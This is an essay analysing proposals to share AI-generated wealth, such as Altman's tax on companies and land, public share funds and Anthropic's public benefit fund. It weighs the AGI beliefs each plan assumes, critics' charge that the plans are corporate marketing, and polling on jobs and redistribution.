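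This change is smaller than it sounds. The 2021 plan already paid people partly in shares, and when the moderator of the 2022 seminar asked Altman how to make growth inclusive, he answered, "Make everybody an owner." He argued that someone who is given $3,000 resents Amazon's founder for getting richer when its shares rise, but someone who owns an Amazon share is pleased. Gale didn't expect much difference in the short run, but he thought people would be more likely to save shares than cash, which could build up real wealth over ten or twenty years.

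Ownership requires people to believe more than cash payments do, though. Someone who gets $1,000 a month can pay the rent whether AI companies prosper or go bankrupt, while someone who gets shares in them is relying on AI to make large profits. The shares are attractive because they would pay best in the same future in which AI had taken the person's job. But Fortune (2026) raises the possibility that AI companies prove unprofitable and their shares fall. People could then lose work to AI that is useful but makes its owners little money, and get almost nothing from the fund.

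### Which beliefs the plans need

A full argument for either plan includes five claims: that AGI is possible, that it is coming soon, that it will move income from workers to owners, that governments can tax the gains, and that current taxes and benefits are inadequate for the change.

| Claim | Altman's tax on companies and land | A fund of shares donated by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Not needed | Needed for payments large enough to matter |
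| It is coming soon | Not needed | Needed for large payments soon |
| Income will move from workers to owners | Makes the case more urgent | Makes the case more urgent |
| Governments can tax the gains | Needed | Not needed if the donations are voluntary |
| Present taxes and benefits can't cope | Needed, unless people want redistribution anyway | Needed, unless people want redistribution anyway |

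Altman's essay predicts that thinking programs will read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, which was a fairly good forecast. It predicts that they will do assembly-line work within ten years and "almost everything" only in the decades after that. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could accept this timetable. The 2026 paper requires readers to believe more, because its subject is superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) notes "does not currently exist".

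Whether income moves from workers to owners depends on how much of the work AI can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies in three situations: AI is only a tool, AI automates some essential tasks, and AI automates all of them. The last two can affect pay very differently. Suppose a court case needs a written brief and a lawyer to argue it. If AI writes briefs for almost nothing, firms can take on more cases, and lawyers who can argue them become scarce, so their pay may well rise. If AI can also argue the case, and clients and judges allow it, no firm will pay a lawyer more than the machine costs. Workers' share of income could therefore stay steady through years of progress, then fall steeply once AI can do the last essential tasks.

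The effect on wages also depends on how AGI is defined. AGI as LEAP defines it would leave electricians, nurses and cooks with essential work to do, and some of them might earn more. Full automation of labor would leave them without such work, but AI researchers gave that a 50% chance of happening by 2116 in the 2023 survey and by 2098 in the 2024 one. A plan that assumes wages will collapse everywhere is a plan for full automation, even when its supporters cite much earlier dates for AGI.

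A weaker version of the claim doesn't depend on job losses. Gardels notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares. If AI added $10 trillion to the value of American companies, that group would gain $9.3 trillion, or about $370,000 per adult, and everyone else would gain about $3,100 each. Inequality would rise sharply from the stock-market boom alone, which is probably the best argument for sharing ownership.

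### Can governments tax the gains?

Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but worried that if the government taxed companies and land, some people would avoid the tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that this didn't matter much, because a yacht doesn't grow in value year after year as a successful company does. He would have liked a wealth tax on individuals but thought it too hard to run.

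Companies might also move abroad. Altman would tax them according to the share of their revenue that comes from the United States. Gale thought the international problems were solvable, since the United States already taxes foreign firms on what they earn there. Workers abroad are harder to help. If an American company's AI replaces call-center staff in the Philippines, an American fund pays them nothing. Altman told the seminar that the world would eventually need a global solution. Gale expected money to flow toward the countries ahead in AI until then.

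A question at the end of the seminar raised the possibility that there may be little profit left to tax. If AI does nearly all the work and companies compete hard, prices should fall close to the cost of production. The gains would then reach people as cheaper goods, which helps anyone who still has an income. Altman answered briefly that people would still pay extra for status, exclusivity and good design. Land would also keep its value because its supply is limited, so the tax on land is the safer half of his plan.

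Donated shares would avoid the tax problem but still face a legal one. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in AI companies, although President Trump was interested and the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. Fortune reported in June that the administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold shares in private companies, or would have to use a government-affiliated body.

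### Do present taxes and benefits fall short?

Gale agreed with Altman on taxes. The American income tax now falls more on labor and less on capital than it used to, so raising it to pay for the effects of AI would mostly tax the workers whom AI threatens. He rejected a tax on robots because nobody can define a robot, since even a washing machine saves labor.

He thought the government could do a good deal on benefits with tools it already understands. It could greatly enlarge the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, so that someone earning $10 an hour might get another $20 from the government. It could guarantee jobs, or combine a basic income with a value-added tax. He had found that this combination could favor poorer households more than the income tax does.

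These tools assume that most people still have wages to top up. If income from labor went to zero, Gale said, "that's just a totally different world". He used driverless cars to show why speed matters. Replacing all drivers overnight would be very disruptive, but over many years drivers would move to other work. So the claim that present policy can't cope depends heavily on AGI coming soon, and people who expect a slow transition have good reason to prefer Gale's tools to a new fund.

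### Planning for something that may not happen

People can support a plan without believing the forecast behind it, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Under one such plan in OpenAI's paper, income support, wage insurance and cash payments would expand automatically if AI-related job losses passed a set threshold and shrink again as the job market recovered, according to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*.

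The probability needed to justify such a law is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $2 billion to prepare and maintain and would prevent $500 billion of hardship if AGI arrived suddenly. The law is then worth having if the chance of a sudden arrival is above 0.4%. The median LEAP expert's answers imply a chance of about 20% that AGI will arrive by 2039, fifty times the break-even figure. Even someone who thought the experts were wildly overconfident might support the law, though this argument would not persuade people who think AGI is impossible.

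It is difficult, however, to design a trigger that goes off at the right time. Companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and no statistic records the graduates they never hired. The trigger in Altman's essay, 50% economic growth, would go off after about 13 years of ordinary growth, whether or not AI contributed to it. His 13-year figure also seems to include inflation, since American output grew by only about a quarter in real terms over that period, so high inflation could trigger the full tax too. A better signal of AGI would be 50% real growth within five years, or 8.4% a year, which the United States has rarely seen outside wartime.

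Triggers also work better for taxes than for ownership. A government can wait for AGI and then tax the companies that built it. If it wants to buy their shares, it has to do so before everyone knows AGI is coming, or pay a price that already reflects the news.

Anthropic has a plan that partly avoids the need to agree on whether AGI has arrived. In October it committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and its board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). A tenfold rise includes five such steps, so the fund could reach 15%. But the company owns the fund, the board decides whether to add shares, and the money may go mainly to nonprofits. Elon Musk suggested giving the shares directly to the public, and promised every American child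 one share in SpaceX, then worth about $146.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than design. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) argued that OpenAI's ideas would become viable only if AI caused enough disruption to "profoundly scramble" America's political coalitions. Altman's own example, Franklin Roosevelt's safety net, supports this. Nobody would have thought it possible five years earlier, but Roosevelt enacted it during the Great Depression, when people could see the need for it. Even a low probability of AGI makes a plan worthwhile, but it may not be enough to get the plan passed. Waiting for disruption is also risky, because by then the owners of successful AI companies would have far more money to spend on opposing a tax.

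### Support without belief in AGI

Many people would support redistribution whatever happens with AI. Gale told the seminar that he was much more sympathetic to a basic income than most economists, "even before considering the potential downside of the AI revolution". The land tax goes back to Henry George, an American economist of the late 1800s, who argued that landowners shouldn't keep gains that the surrounding community creates. Altman thinks it is "really bad" that about half of Americans own no shares or land, which would be a reason for his fund even without AI.

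Someone can also accept everything Altman expects and still reject the plan. *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro, 2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, praises the parts of OpenAI's paper that would remove regulation but condemns its "central planning and redistribution". Weeks, by contrast, objects that private schemes could make people dependent on companies, and wants progressive taxes that legislators control.

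At the seminar, the economist Daniel Susskind raised what he calls the contribution problem. He argued that societies hold together partly because people see one another working and paying taxes, and that payments to everyone could weaken that bond. Gale replied that studies of basic income find only a modest reduction in work. That answers the worry that people would choose to stop working, but Susskind is concerned about people who can't contribute because no one needs their work. Altman agreed with Susskind and called a basic income "only half the solution".

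Belief in AGI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for supporting these plans, but it does affect which plan makes sense. People who want redistribution regardless of AGI have little reason to tie it to the share prices of a few AI companies, and would do better with a broad tax.

### Why doubters read the plans as advertising

The plans look different to someone who doubts that AGI is possible or near. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) calls OpenAI's paper "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals". He argues that it shifts discussion from OpenAI's present products to problems that would arise only with superabundance, and that solving them requires the infrastructure OpenAI wants to build.

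Salvaggio's best evidence is that OpenAI earlier opposed similar measures. California's bill SB 1047 would have required outside audits of the most advanced models, incident reports and protections for whistleblowers, and would have set up a public computing cluster. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it, and he did. The 2026 paper proposes auditing, incident reporting and wider access to AI. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state passing such a law instead of the federal government. Fortune (2026) reported similar criticism, including the charge that the ideas are a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

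Salvaggio also says the fund would enroll every citizen in a generative AI mutual fund. Voters who owned shares in AI companies might be slower to support rules that would lower the share price. Altman sees this effect as a benefit, because "everyone will want America to do better", though he says the government would still need to balance share prices against other goods, such as the environment. Prospect suggests that a national fund might best be seen as a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". Both sides agree that ownership would change how people vote, but they differ on whether AI companies' success is good for everyone else.

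A plan that takes effect only if AGI arrives costs a government or a company nothing if it doesn't, so a company can advertise one at little expense. Commitments that cost money now are better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI has paid for some work on its ideas. In August, its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects. If each grant stayed within the $100,000 limit that OpenAI set in April, they came to at most $1.4 million in cash.

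Anthropic's 5% pledge is much larger, worth about $50 billion at the valuation of almost $1 trillion it reached earlier in the year. But Anthropic announced it while preparing to sell shares to the public, made it subject to shareholders' approval, and left open who would benefit. Gary Marcus said the company was "playing games", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but said he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening.

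Some of this scepticism is fair, but a plan that helps its author could still work. Altman's tax would make OpenAI hand over 2.5% of its shares every year, which would be a strange proposal if the only aim were to raise the company's value. Backing a bill that named a percentage would be a good test of OpenAI's sincerity.

### What polls show about jobs and redistribution

Polls show that many people accept one of the five claims, that AI will take jobs. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, including majorities of every party, age and income group, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fewer (54%) saw a high risk that it would increase inequality, including 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans. Republicans who see a high risk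 to jobs therefore often don't see a high risk of greater inequality. The belief about inequality matters more for the plans, because they are meant to correct who gets the gains.

Experts' views on job losses are harder to compare with these, and none of the figures below is an expert counterpart to the 65%. In their dates for full automation, AI researchers estimate when machines could do every job, not how many people will be unemployed. The National cites research from the International Monetary Fund that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, but some of those jobs will become easier rather than disappear. Prospect mentions studies projecting that a few occupations, such as programming, web design and court reporting, will lose half or more of their jobs.

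In the October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times. That protection could mean retraining, limits on AI, a basic income or a tax on OpenAI. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), by CSAIP, a group that combines polling with policy design, measured support for 79 separate policies, including a sovereign wealth fund, wage insurance, taxes on AI and "data dividends". CSAIP showed respondents arguments for and against the policies. It says some policies that match the scale of the problem "face an uphill battle" for public support.

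Basic income seems to be one of the harder policies to sell, at least to local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 that asked officials about many measures, including higher corporate taxes, wage subsidies and stronger safety nets. Basic income was the only one that met strong opposition. That fits Altman's move from cash to ownership, though he gave a different reason for it. Local officials are also not typical voters.

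### Do people who expect AGI want its wealth shared?

The survey of local officials also comes closest to testing the link between what people expect of AI and what they want done about it. More officials expected AI to lower incomes in their communities (41%) than to raise them (22%), and more expected it to increase inequality (38%) than to reduce it (10%). But party shaped their policy preferences more than these expectations did. Democrats favored nearly every policy, including basic income, more than Republicans did. If the same is true of AGI, persuading people that it is near would win less support for a wealth fund than the fund's advocates might hope.

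CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from September, did link worry about lost jobs to a different policy, since the worry was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. That makes sense, because someone who fears for a job might rather slow AI down and keep the job than lose it and be paid from a fund. The poll can't show which view came first.

A survey of Swedes offers little support for either plan. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked when AI would lead to computers or robots able to do all types of jobs as well as people, when it would bring mass unemployment, and when it would bring much better living standards, along with questions about several other changes. Most respondents thought that none of these three would ever happen. Only 12% expected AGI within ten years, whereas almost half of Americans in a 2025 poll expected "expert-level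 AI" within two. The Swedish question sets a far harder standard because it covers all jobs, but most respondents also rejected both the danger and the abundance that Altman describes.

These surveys don't show what percentage of people both believe that AGI is coming soon and want to share out its wealth. Multiplying the percentages who hold each view would work only if the two answers were unrelated, and they almost certainly aren't. Separate polls can only put wide limits on the overlap. If 49% of a group expect expert-level AI within two years and 65% of the same group see a high risk to jobs, between 14% and 49% believe both. Adding a third belief held by 60% lowers the minimum to zero. Even these limits are rough, because different people answered the questions a year apart.

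One survey could measure the overlap by asking the same people when they expect AGI, with the term defined, then about jobs and inequality, and then about a basic income and a public wealth fund. To learn whether belief in AGI changes what people want, researchers would need an experiment. They could tell a random third of respondents that experts expect AGI within five years, tell another third that experts expect it after 2060, tell the rest nothing, and compare the groups' support for each policy. They should also ask about slowing AI down, because people who come to believe that AGI is near may prefer having no AGI to owning a share of it.
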